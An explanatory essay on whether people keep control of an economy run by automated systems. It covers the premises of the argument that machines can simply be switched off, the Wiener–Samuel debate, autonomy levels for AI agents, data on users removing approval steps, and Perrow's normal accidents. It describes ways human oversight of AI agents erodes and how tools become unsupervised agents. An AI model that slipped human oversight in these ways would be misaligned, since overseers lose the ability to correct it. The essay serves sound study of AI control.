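# Keeping human control of an economy run by automated systems

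## Why might people stay in charge of machines they can unplug?

Automation means using machines to do tasks that people would otherwise do. It began on a large scale with the steam-driven factories of the Industrial Revolution, reached offices with the computer, and now extends to tasks such as writing software and answering customers. If automation went far enough, machines would produce nearly everything an economy sells. Engineers, economists and political theorists have long asked whether people would still decide what such an economy does.

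A common answer, the disconnection argument, is that people would stay in charge because most machines do one narrow job and start when somebody starts them. Somebody can also disconnect them by cutting their power, their network access or their permission to act. A loom gains no authority over a weaver by weaving more cloth, and on this view neither would ten million looms. The argument is right about many machines, but it needs more premises than people usually state, and how strong it looks depends on what one means by "control".

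### What control requires

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to get done, whereas much writing on AI treats loss of control as a failure to restrain a machine. The paper defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone desires. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner gets what he wanted but was not in control, because he could not have done it reliably. A traveller who aims to exceed the speed of light has not set an attainable goal.

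The definition separates whoever sets the goals, who may be a person, a company or a whole country, from the system that they use to reach them. Being in control then takes four things:

- People must be able to set goals, and to set them again when circumstances change or an attempt fails.
- The system must run a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, in which each round of sensing picks up the results of the last action.
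- The system must have enough capacity to meet whatever disturbs it, a condition that W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), stated in 1956 as the law of requisite variety.
- Where parts of the system have goals of their own, those goals must be aligned closely enough with the goals of the whole.

An office thermostat illustrates most of this. Someone wants the room at 20°C, give or take two degrees. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks the capacity to keep it there, and so does a powerful one that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues add a subtler case, a heater with ample power whose setting never lets it run at full strength. A system may do less than it is able to, and the room stays warm only if the heater actually delivers enough heat.

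The thermostat has no goals of its own, so the paper illustrates alignment with a delivery company. It doesn't matter to the company whether a driver learns the guitar after work, but it matters a great deal whether the driver intends to deliver the parcels. When bad weather closes a road, the company must also replace the goal it set that morning.

Control in this sense is always somebody's control of something, and it comes in degrees. Nobody has absolute control of anything, because no loop is free of faults and no system can meet every disturbance. Chin and colleagues write control as a function of a goal *g* and a system *s*, where *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of attaining it. Someone controls *g* if at least one such *s* is available to them, so they can control a goal without controlling every part of it. The delivery company, for example,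 controls whether parcels arrive on time but leaves the driving to the driver.

People can still control a machine that chooses some of its own steps, because control doesn't require commanding each one. But people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, which are less able to serve their purpose even though no machine runs them.

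Some theorists would reply that nobody controls anything as large as an economy. Chin and colleagues discuss a version of this argument from Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that social systems follow their own logic and that an outsider can perturb them but never command them. The answer, which seems right, is that Watson and Brezovec recommend something very close to control by incentives and constraints when they suggest watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions. A central bank doesn't set any shop's prices, but it controls inflation in the sense that matters here if it can choose an inflation target, come near it in most years and choose another later.

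### One factory, four ideas

Suppose machines do all the work in a bottle factory, from melting the glass to packing the bottles. Each morning a manager enters the number of bottles to make and presses a button, and each machine repeats a fixed sequence until it reaches that number. The factory is fully automated, but its machines have almost no autonomy, which is the extent to which a machine chooses its own steps and acts without waiting for a person's instruction or approval.

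The owner might then reorganise the factory so that people do half the work by hand again, while a planning program forecasts demand, fixes the week's output, orders sand and signs up suppliers without asking anyone. The factory would be less automated than before but far more autonomous. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) makes a similar distinction. Automation follows fixed rules through predefined tasks, while an autonomous system performs tasks independently in some particular setting. The share of national output that machines produce is therefore a measure of automation, and doesn't by itself show how autonomous those machines are.

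The manager of the reorganised factory has formal control over the planning program, which is the right to decide, including the right to overrule it. Effective control is the ability to get those decisions carried out. If she sees a summary once a month while the program commits the firm to contracts within minutes, she has little more than formal control. If she receives a daily stock count and every order above a certain sum must wait for her signature, her control becomes effective with no change in her legal position.

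Liu and Xu ask for the same thing, which they call "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates on autonomous weapons. They require that human choices shape the outcome, not just that people have the right to operate the system. For example, a doctor who disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion must be able to change it, and the changed result must take effect.

People have long complained about the gap between control in theory and control in practice. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, quotes the microbiologist René Dubos, who said technology cannot in theory escape human control but in practice follows an essentially independent course.

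### The argument and its six premises

Advocates of the disconnection argument usually state four premises, in one form of words or another:

1. Narrowness: each machine does one narrow task.
2. Instruction: each machine acts only when a person instructs it to.
3. Cheap disconnection: people can disconnect any machine at small cost.
4. Timely understanding: people understand each machine well enough to step in before it does serious harm.

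The argument also needs two assumptions that tend to go unsaid:

5. Separate failure: machines fail one at a time.
6. Faithful switch-holding: whoever holds the switch acts for people at large.

Suppose all six conditions hold. When a machine goes wrong, people bear the harm it does before someone steps in, plus the cost of disconnecting it and doing without it until it works again. Narrowness confines the harm to a single task, and timely understanding stops it from growing for long. Cheap disconnection keeps the cost small. Because machines fail separately, the most that people face at any one moment is the harm and cost of the worst single failure, not the sum across all machines. Instruction means that the disconnected machine stays off and the others keep pursuing goals that people gave them. Faithful switch-holding means that the person at the switch uses it when people at large would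 want her to.

That bound does not depend on *N* or on the share of output that machines produce. Whether machines make 5 per cent of a country's goods or 95 per cent, the country faces one broken machine at a time, with someone standing by who can turn it off. A thousand times as many machines will break down roughly a thousand times as often and will need many more people to watch them. Separate failure, read strictly, already covers this, since it requires that someone be free to attend to each breakdown before the next one starts.

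A switch alone would not give people control in the sense of Chin and colleagues, because its holder could stop bottles from being made but could not get them made. The premises together give people more control. People can set and change the goals because machines act on instructions, and people can stop a machine and give it new ones. In the control loop, timely understanding lets people sense and decide, and the switch lets them act. Because people lose little by disconnecting a machine, and machines fail separately, people have the capacity to deal with whatever goes wrong. Narrow machines that wait for instructions have no goals to align, and the people between them and the public are aligned if they hold the switches faithfully, as the premises assume.

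So the conclusion follows from the premises, even if the automated share of output is very high. A critic has to deny a premise, and can reasonably argue that a rising share may undermine the premises themselves. Disconnecting one bottle factory causes little disruption while others can fill its orders, but much more once they cannot. The novelist Samuel Butler raised this worry about dependence in the nineteenth century. Rejecting a premise removes one proof that people keep control, but they might still keep it in another way, as the delivery company does with drivers who make their own decisions all day.

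### Wiener against Samuel, and against himself

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics, took both sides of this argument within a decade. He made the reassuring case in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Arthur Samuel (1981), who dates the paper to 1952, quotes its main claims in a set of comments with the same title. Wiener held that the machine stood "at a much lower level of organization and complexity" than the human organism. Its dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. If people accepted "the primacy of man over his means of production", he saw no reason why the age of the machine should not be a great age of prosperity and culture.

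That last condition, that people come before their machines, nearly assumes the conclusion. But Wiener gave reasons to accept it. He argued that computers would stay narrow and far cruder than brains, and that they followed instructions without wanting anything.

Wiener had not always been so calm. In a passage from his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, which Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reproduces, he thought the automatic factory made the dominance of machines that Butler had imagined "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". A few years later, at a dinner for managers in Manhattan, he gave what TIME's *Come the Revolution* described as his "standard warning" that automatic factories might come into use too quickly. And in 1950, in a passage that *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes, he feared that machines "helpless by themselves" might serve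 some people "to increase their control over the rest of the race". This last warning contradicts the premise of faithful switch-holding but not the other five, because the machine in it is entirely docile.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* in May, therefore reversed the position of one calm earlier paper. Wiener had not been a lifelong optimist. The article, reworked from a lecture he gave the previous December, attacked a different premise. He attributed to the man in the street the view that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, so a machine must always remain open to human interference. He thought people should reject this view entirely.

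Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program assigns fixed weights to features of a position, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review its earlier games, works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games it won, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could clearly outplay its programmer. He concluded that machines like this "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

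A checkers program can beat its author without harming anyone, but Wiener argued that speed makes such surprises dangerous. Machines work faster than people, who may understand what a machine has done only long after it has finished, when their criticism is too late to matter. "We may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," he wrote. A driver who reacts slowly may hit a wall before he can stop the car. Wiener also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be perfectly sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. An operator's ability to intervene is useless without the information he needs to know when to use it.

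His commercial example was a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The example is useful because the owner's only problem is that he understands the situation too late. The factory does only one thing, which is what he told it to do, and no other machine has failed. He has every reason to turn it off and could do so at little cost.

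Wiener also used the example of a clever slave to question whether people can stay in charge by giving instructions. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A Greek philosopher owned by a less intelligent Roman must often have directed his master's actions. Applied to machines, the argument is that an owner who relies on a machine's judgement will end up issuing instructions that the machine suggested. This argument is weaker than the one about speed because it rests on an analogy, and the philosopher had wishes of his own, which nobody had shown a checkers program to have.

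Wiener advised that people who start a machine that runs too fast for them to interfere with "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022) notes that the AI researcher Stuart Russell has since returned to Wiener's observations to question the basic assumptions of his field.

Samuel, who worked at IBM and had written the checkers program, published his refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He insists that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will", in passages collected in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argues that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. It will do none of the things that people fear until someone has instructed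 it how to do them. The press took this as reassurance from the industry. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a newspaper page from that year on which "IBM experts" promise that electronic brains pose no threat.

Samuel argued that a machine acts only on instruction, disputing Wiener's claim that a learning machine escapes its maker's control. His reply is hard to fault on its own terms, since he wrote the procedure that produced the checkers program's new weights. But "acts only on instruction" can mean either that everything a machine does traces back to something a person put in, or that the machine waits for a person before each step that matters. Samuel's reply establishes the first meaning, which doesn't help the owner of the bottle factory, whose machines followed his program at every point. He would have been saved if the factory had stopped each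 month and waited for a new order. The argument that people can disconnect the machines requires either machines that wait or people who watch closely enough to make waiting unnecessary. Wiener was asking whether people can watch that closely.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981 he sent comments on the calm paper to P. R. Masani, the mathematician who edited Wiener's collected works. He found the paper level-headed, but saw in Wiener's later writings an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and he judged that those fears had proved largely unjustified.

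Samuel gives up a surprising amount of the calm paper's argument in these comments. Wiener's confidence had come partly from the physical crudeness of computers compared with the brain. Samuel answered that a chip would soon hold a million circuit elements on a square centimetre. Storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought beyond computers, had become their principal use. In one draft Samuel expected computers to "invade many of the domains" that Wiener had placed off limits. He therefore disputed that computers were narrow, or at least that they would stay narrow, yet he added in revision that the conclusion was "still valid". With narrowness in doubt, that conclusion depends heavily on the machine's lack of a will.

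Samuel's verdict on Wiener's fears should carry only modest weight. Computers had spread: Hong counts seven general-purpose digital machines in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. But Samuel himself wrote in 1981 that the automatic factory was "still not fully realized". Two decades without disaster do little to favour either man, because the economy had yet to build the automatic factory Wiener warned about.

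By February 1964, Wiener was less alarmed than Samuel's description suggests. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview from that month, he called a takeover by thinking robots science fiction, unless people decide to "leave it all to Tin Mike". He thought people who use the machine to extend their own powers can keep it under control, and he saw the danger in laziness or cowardice about making decisions. This shifts the weak point again, from the machine's speed to its owner's willingness to choose. In Chin and colleagues' terms, that is a failure to set goals, and the switch then resembles the heater that never runs at full strength.

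### Three ways of being superior to a machine

Wiener and Samuel talked past each other partly because each believed in a different kind of human superiority. Wiener was thinking of judgement, and Samuel of who gives the orders. The claim that people will remain superior to machines can mean that people judge better, that machines need people's work, or that the law gives people the final say.

Legal authority, better judgement and indispensable work can belong to different people in the same factory. If a nine-year-old inherits a bottle works, she has legal authority, which a guardian exercises for her. The sales clerk who sees a glut coming has better judgement than the planning program. The engineer does indispensable work because only she knows how to relight the furnace. If she stays home, production stops, whatever the owner or the clerk thinks.

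Having better judgement than machines helps people understand in time what the machines are doing. In 1960 Wiener still thought people had this advantage, and called the brain a far more efficient control apparatus than the machine in the higher areas of logic. In 1964 he said that computers could not compare with people in handling data that "haven't yet jelled". But he expected the advantage to narrow. He thought the brain would do better at some level for a long time, but that this level might keep rising. Better judgement is also not enough while it lasts, since the bankrupt bottle-maker was surely wiser than his machines.

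Workers whose labour is indispensable have a separate source of control, because they can stop working. None of the six premises relies on it. Hong recounts how the critic Lewis Mumford argued in 1964 that large centralised technical systems had always had one serious weakness, their dependence on human beings who resist and sometimes disobey, and that automation had at last overcome it. In his interview that year, Wiener similarly observed that a man could no longer generate enough physical energy to buy the food for his own body, and that society would have to value people on some basis other than their jobs. This source of control depends heavily on the share of output that machines produce. The disconnection argument can ignore that share only because it does not rely on workers being able to stop work.

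When most people say that a machine is just property, they are thinking of legal authority. This authority matters for easy disconnection because it gives the owner the right to turn a machine off. Better machines don't weaken it, since improving a planning program doesn't change who owns the factory. But on its own, legal authority is only formal control, even when it is as complete as the Roman's authority over his philosopher in Wiener's example.

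## Will machines stay simple and wait for instructions?

The disconnection argument depends on each machine doing one narrow task and acting only when a person tells it to. Most factory robots still fit that description, but a growing class of software does not. AI researchers have argued since at least 2012 over whether anyone needs such software, or whether simpler tools could do the same work.

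### The machines in use now

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's association, publishes the usual count of industrial robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, released in September 2026, put the number in operation in 2025 at a record five million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, and IFR expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. People still greatly outnumber robots in manufacturing. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) gives an average of 177 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, or about one robot for every 56 people.

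More than half of new industrial robots are installed for handling, which means picking things up and putting them down, as in loading a press or stacking boxes. Müller counts 541,302 installations in 2023, and HolonIQ's *Installations of industrial robots by application globally, 2023* (2024) shows that nearly 300,000 of them were for handling.

IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) repeats the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An arm that welds car doors this year could pack bottles next year, once somebody has fitted a gripper and written a new program. A robot that repeats one task all day is limited by its program, which its owner can replace with a broader one. The Robot Report's *IFR names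 top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026) lists AI that gives robots greater autonomy first.

Humanoid robots remain rare. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*, a Romanian report on the IFR figures, puts worldwide sales for industrial and professional use at about 7,000 in 2025. Buyers wanted many of those to generate training data for AI models, and carmakers testing them typically use fewer than ten. Bank of America expects shipments of 1.2 million by 2030.

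Software has moved faster. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses itself. One of the most widely used is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, which writes and runs software on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works alone. It timed each turn, from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and then shortened somewhat.

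By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. But new users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They let the agent work until something looked wrong and no longer checked each step in advance.

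Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) made by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. That figure is rough because Claude did the classifying and the data showed only single actions. Someone may have reviewed the work later without Anthropic being able to tell.

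*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 prominent agents from many developers, using public documents and the developers' replies. Some coding agents require confirmation before they edit a file or run a command, while some browser agents stop only for risky steps such as logging in and paying. Six of the products, all for businesses, let an agent start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved during the task. Such an agent doesn't wait for a new instruction but follows a standing rule, which someone may have written months earlier and may have forgotten.

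### Placing a thermostat and a coding agent on one scale

Engineers have graded machine autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. The car industry has its own levels for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each named after the part that the user plays:

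1. Operator: the user plans the work and directs every action, and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: user and agent plan and work together, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only in risky situations that somebody specified beforehand.
5. Observer: the user can only monitor.

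Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single agent that a user asks to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it and keeps the data analysis for herself. At level 3, she can ask for changes to the plan but may have no way to take over the work. With the same model and tools, the agent is equally capable at every level, so its developer decides how autonomous it is.

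The scale gives odd results for older machines, which its authors did not have in mind:

| Machine | What it chooses | User's role while it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Heat on or heat off | Observer (5) |
| Welding robot | Nothing, since a person programmed the path | Observer (5) |
| Trading program | What to trade, when and how much, within rules that people wrote | Approver or observer (4 or 5) |
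| Coding agent | Which files to read, what to change, which commands to run | Anything from operator to observer (1 to 5), depending on settings |

If we judge autonomy only by the user's role, a thermostat is more autonomous than a coding agent that needs permission for every command. Feng and colleagues accept this kind of result. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and separate it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Their example of high autonomy and low agency is an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running unsupervised in the background all day. Autonomy in the fuller sense, which includes how much a machine chooses for itself, depends on both columns of the table.

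The two columns also correspond to two premises of the disconnection argument. Narrowness restricts what a machine can choose, and instruction keeps a person involved while it runs. A thermostat breaks the second premise when it turns on the heating without asking anyone, but nobody minds because it can only turn the heating on or off. A coding agent at level 1 has far more choices, but a person approves each one. Problems start when a machine has many choices and a person only observes it.

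Such machines are already on sale, according to the AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues. It rates chat assistants at autonomy levels 1 to 3, browser agents at 4 to 5, and business agents often at 3 to 5 once a company has deployed them. ChatGPT Agent answers simple questions at level 1 and uses websites for its user at level 4, in the same chat window. Its user may not expect a request to have consequences outside that window.

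These ratings don't show how common such agents are, because the Index included only general-purpose agents that reach at least level 2. Other scales also set the top level higher. One scale compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from a system that can do a single automated task, such as a thermostat or a welding robot, to one that can do all tasks without oversight or control. According to the same survey, no fully autonomous agent is in operation yet.

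If the world's machines were ranked by autonomy, most of the five million industrial robots would be at the low end, and an unknown number of software agents would be spread over the rest. Agents are hard to count because a company can start a thousand copies of one in the morning and delete them by evening.

### The case that tools are enough

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that people worried about powerful AI had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can but only displays them. In his account, both tools and agents calculate which action would do best on some measure. An agent then takes that action, while a tool reports it to the user along with its likely effects and some alternatives.

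Suppose a company wants a factory that makes as many bottles as possible for each dollar spent. Karnofsky's tool would return a set of drawings, a budget and a few runner-up designs. If the company's engineers noticed that the winning design saved money by leaving out fire exits, they could correct the measure and ask again. The tool would do nothing between questions, and people would buy the land, sign the contracts and build the factory.

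But a factory has thousands of parts, and its complete plan may be too much for anyone to check. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a design that makes checking easier. His design, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job with bounded resources and time. Some of the services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover any task a single general agent could do.

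For the bottle factory, one service would forecast demand and several others would propose competing layouts. Another would simulate the heat in the furnace, and another would look for faults in the other services' proposals. Each would have a budget and a deadline and would stop when it delivered its result. The simulation service would have no access to purchasing, so even if it got the heat badly wrong, it could not order the wrong bricks. People would compare the results at each stage and decide which design to take further.

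In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would not even recommend actions. One part generates theories to explain data, and the other answers questions using those theories. Both parts keep track of uncertainty, so the system gives its answers as probabilities.

An engineer might give Scientist AI a furnace design and ask whether the lining will last ten years. The system would weigh several theories of how molten glass wears away brick, and might put the probability at 70 per cent. She could then ask which laboratory test would most reduce the uncertainty, and run it herself. The training would reward explaining data, not getting factories built, so it should not push the answers towards approving the project. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guard on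 agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes harm, and a fixed rule would block the action if that chance were too high. Scientist AI had been proposed but not yet built.

These three designs make a good case that a machine can be very capable without acting on its own. They give less assurance that it will stay that way, because anyone could turn such a system into an agent with a little extra software. Karnofsky's tool becomes an agent if its plan goes straight to a program that places orders. Drexler's services become part of one if another service assigns them work and chooses what to do with the results. Even Scientist AI could become part of an agent if a program repeatedly queried it for the next action most likely to get the factory built by June and carried out each answer.

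A tool that waits for instructions may also get them from another machine. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so an agent at level 1 may operate with no person involved. *The Robot Economy* (Arduengo and Sentis, 2018) outlines a commercial version in which a robot customer posts a digital contract, another robot does the work, other computers on the network check the result, and payment follows. Arduengo and Sentis wrote that robots had so far taken part in the economy mainly by producing goods and had hardly begun to act as buyers. In their scheme, each robot would wait for an instruction before acting, but none of the instructions would need to come from a person.

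### Why owners turn tools into agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect that people who build and buy AI systems will favor agents, which act on their own, over tools that wait for instructions. His economic reason is that an agent gets more done because it doesn't have to wait for a person, who works more slowly. He also argued that an agent learns better because it can choose its own actions and observe the results.

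The economic reason to let machines work without waiting for approval can be strong. If a job has 50 steps, and each step takes one minute of machine time and ten minutes to approve, the job takes 50 × (1 + 10) = 550 minutes, or a little over nine hours. Without approvals, it takes 50 minutes.

Suppose the owner buys a machine that is ten times as fast. Without approvals, the job takes 5 minutes instead of 50. With approvals, it takes 505 minutes instead of 550, a saving of only 8 per cent. In general, if a step takes *m* minutes and an approval takes *a*, approvals make the job 1 + *a*/*m* times as long. That factor was 11 for the old machine and is 101 for the new one. So as machines get faster, an owner who approves every step gains very little and falls further behind a competitor who doesn't.

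If the reviewer spends the ten minutes reading, she can approve 48 steps in an eight-hour day, slightly fewer than one job requires. If the request mostly sits in her inbox until she returns from a meeting, she can supervise many jobs at once, and the approvals cost her employer little money, though they delay the work. A company can shorten the inbox delay by hiring a second reviewer, but careful reading is harder to speed up without making the review worse.

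The owner can also ask for fewer approvals. Requiring one for every ten steps would cut the original job to 100 minutes. Only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that rate held for this job and a person approved only the irreversible steps, approvals would add four minutes on average, for a total of 54. But someone would have to recognise the irreversible steps before the machine took them, and a hundred reversible mistakes can still take weeks to undo.

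Branwen argues that a system that learns only from records other people made cannot collect the information it lacks. A thousand reports about furnaces may not describe what happens at a particular temperature, but an agent that controls a test furnace can set that temperature and observe the result. Branwen extends the point to choices inside the computer, such as which data to study or how long to work on a problem. Samuel's checkers program was an early case, since it improved by reviewing games it had played itself.

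This is a good argument for letting machines act while they learn, but it applies less to what they should do afterwards. A program can learn from its mistakes in running simulated furnaces, then be used only to advise on real ones. Drexler's report makes this separation between developing a system and using it. The separation fails where the system has to keep learning on the job, or where no simulation is good enough. Of Branwen's two reasons, the disadvantage of waiting is therefore more relevant to the machines people will actually use.

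### What people did with agents in 2025 and 2026

Much of what has happened since supports Branwen's view. ChatGPT appeared in 2022 as a program that answered questions, and its developer later gave it the ability to take actions. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 24 were released or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. The change has gone furthest in software. Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, more than doubled after late 2025.

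People also drop approvals on tasks with many steps, where the 50-step example suggests the temptation is greatest. Among the tool calls that Anthropic studied, 87 per cent on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67 per cent on complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. It also suspects that experienced users, who allow more independence anyway, bring the harder tasks. Inside the company, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Those users work for the firm that makes the product, so other people may have been slower to trust it.

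Defenders of tools can point to the median turn of 45 seconds. Most of the time, someone asks Claude Code for something small, gets it, and decides what to do next, much as Karnofsky described. Anthropic also concludes that people allow its models less autonomy than the models could handle. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a success rate of 50 per cent, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the machine ran.

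If that is right, greater capability does not automatically bring greater autonomy, as Feng and colleagues argue. But autonomy could then rise quickly without any new invention, because users change a setting.

Developers can also train an agent to stop and ask for instructions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. Users who have switched off approvals rely on the agent's training to determine when it consults them, which protects them much less than a machine that cannot continue without their input.

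I would draw only cautious conclusions from the spread of agents so far, since nearly half of the sampled tool calls were for software engineering and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programming suits agents unusually well because its steps are quick, a computer can test many of the results, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version.

Even so, the evidence is enough to reject the claim that all machines wait for instructions. Samuel was right that a machine's behaviour traces back to something people put into it, and this is still true of a coding agent. But machines are less often required to wait. People once approved each step. Many now approve only the job, and with the event-driven business agents they approve a rule that starts jobs. Machines have also become less narrow, but mainly in software.

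### Where bounded tools still win

By the same formula, approvals delay construction proportionally less than programming, because construction steps take longer. If a furnace lining takes a week to install and cure, a ten-minute approval makes that step only 0.1 per cent longer, so a builder would gain little by skipping it. A company might therefore let an agent try thousands of layouts in simulation, where each attempt takes seconds and breaks nothing, but require a person's approval before anyone orders steel. The agent would work autonomously within the simulation, while people outside it would use the agent as a tool.

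Approvals are also worthwhile where mistakes are very expensive. Suppose that ten minutes of a reviewer's time, plus the delay, cost $20, and that one step in a thousand goes badly wrong. If the reviewer catches every such mistake, checking each step is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than $20,000. If she catches only half, the threshold doubles to $40,000. A misspelt product description costs far less than either amount, while a wrong incision costs far more. Liu and Xu recommend a similar division. They would let AI decide routine matters such as data entry, have people supervise its proposals in content moderation, and leave final decisions in robotic surgery to people.

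Some users want a tool because they want to do the work themselves. Feng and colleagues observe that a language student learns little if an agent produces the whole translation, and they recommend the lowest level of autonomy for people who are developing a skill. They also recommend it for high-stakes expert work, where too little human involvement can make it unclear who is accountable.

For repetitive physical work, a fixed program is usually cheaper and more predictable than an agent. A robot that stacks boxes on a pallet doesn't need the ability to choose other tasks, so factories will probably keep buying narrow robots in large numbers, regardless of how software develops. In faster kinds of work, though, competition may make it hard for firms to keep requiring human approval.

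But limiting a robot to one task protects people less if a person no longer writes its program. An agent could revise the welding paths overnight, send them to two hundred robots and start the morning shift before an engineer looks at them. Each robot would still do one task and follow its instructions exactly.

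## Can many simple machines together slip out of control?

An error in those overnight welding paths would reach all two hundred robots in the same shift. The disconnection argument relies on machines failing one at a time, so that someone can deal with each breakdown before the next. Depending on how they are connected, even simple machines can fail together.

Suppose each of 200 robots has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down on any day, from independent causes such as a worn cable. On average, two break down each day, and a crew that can repair eight a day will fall short less than once in ten years. If the only cause is instead a faulty update that has a 1 per cent chance each day of disabling every robot, the average is still two breakdowns a day. But all 200 robots then break down together about once every hundred days, which is more than the same crew can handle.

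Machines can also cause harm together when none of them is broken. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes isolated failures, where the harm matches the fault in one component, from system failures, where the harm comes from how components interact. System failures are hard to predict, so the paper stresses monitoring for surprises. It takes the distinction from a theory of accidents that began with the study of a nuclear plant.

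### Perrow's two conditions

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after studying the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He explains in *Accidents, Normal* that any part of a system can fail, including its design, its operators and its safety devices. Now and then, two or more small failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it is inevitable in some systems, even if it is very rare.

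One condition is that parts interact in unplanned ways. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can upset the other. On an assembly line, by contrast, a failure in the middle doesn't combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

The other condition, tight coupling, is a lack of slack. Steps cannot wait or change order, and there are few substitutes for a part that fails. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact simply, so engineers can understand what failed even if they cannot stop the flood. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it also has slack, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher. Accidents are hardest to foresee and contain where both conditions hold.

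Both conditions held at Three Mile Island. Four things failed, three of which had failed before, and operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted.

Making the parts simpler does not remove the danger. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, recounts Perrow's case of an airliner flying over Iowa at night. A bundle of wires had chafed where it passed behind a coffee maker. One wire shorted to the coffee maker, and the increased current burned the insulation off other wires. A circuit breaker failed to open, though it worked in later tests, and no warning lights came on. The crew landed the overweight aircraft without flaps or reverse thrust and ran off the end of the runway. An engineer could have understood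 the wire, the breaker and the coffee maker perfectly and still missed the danger, because it came from where the wires ran.

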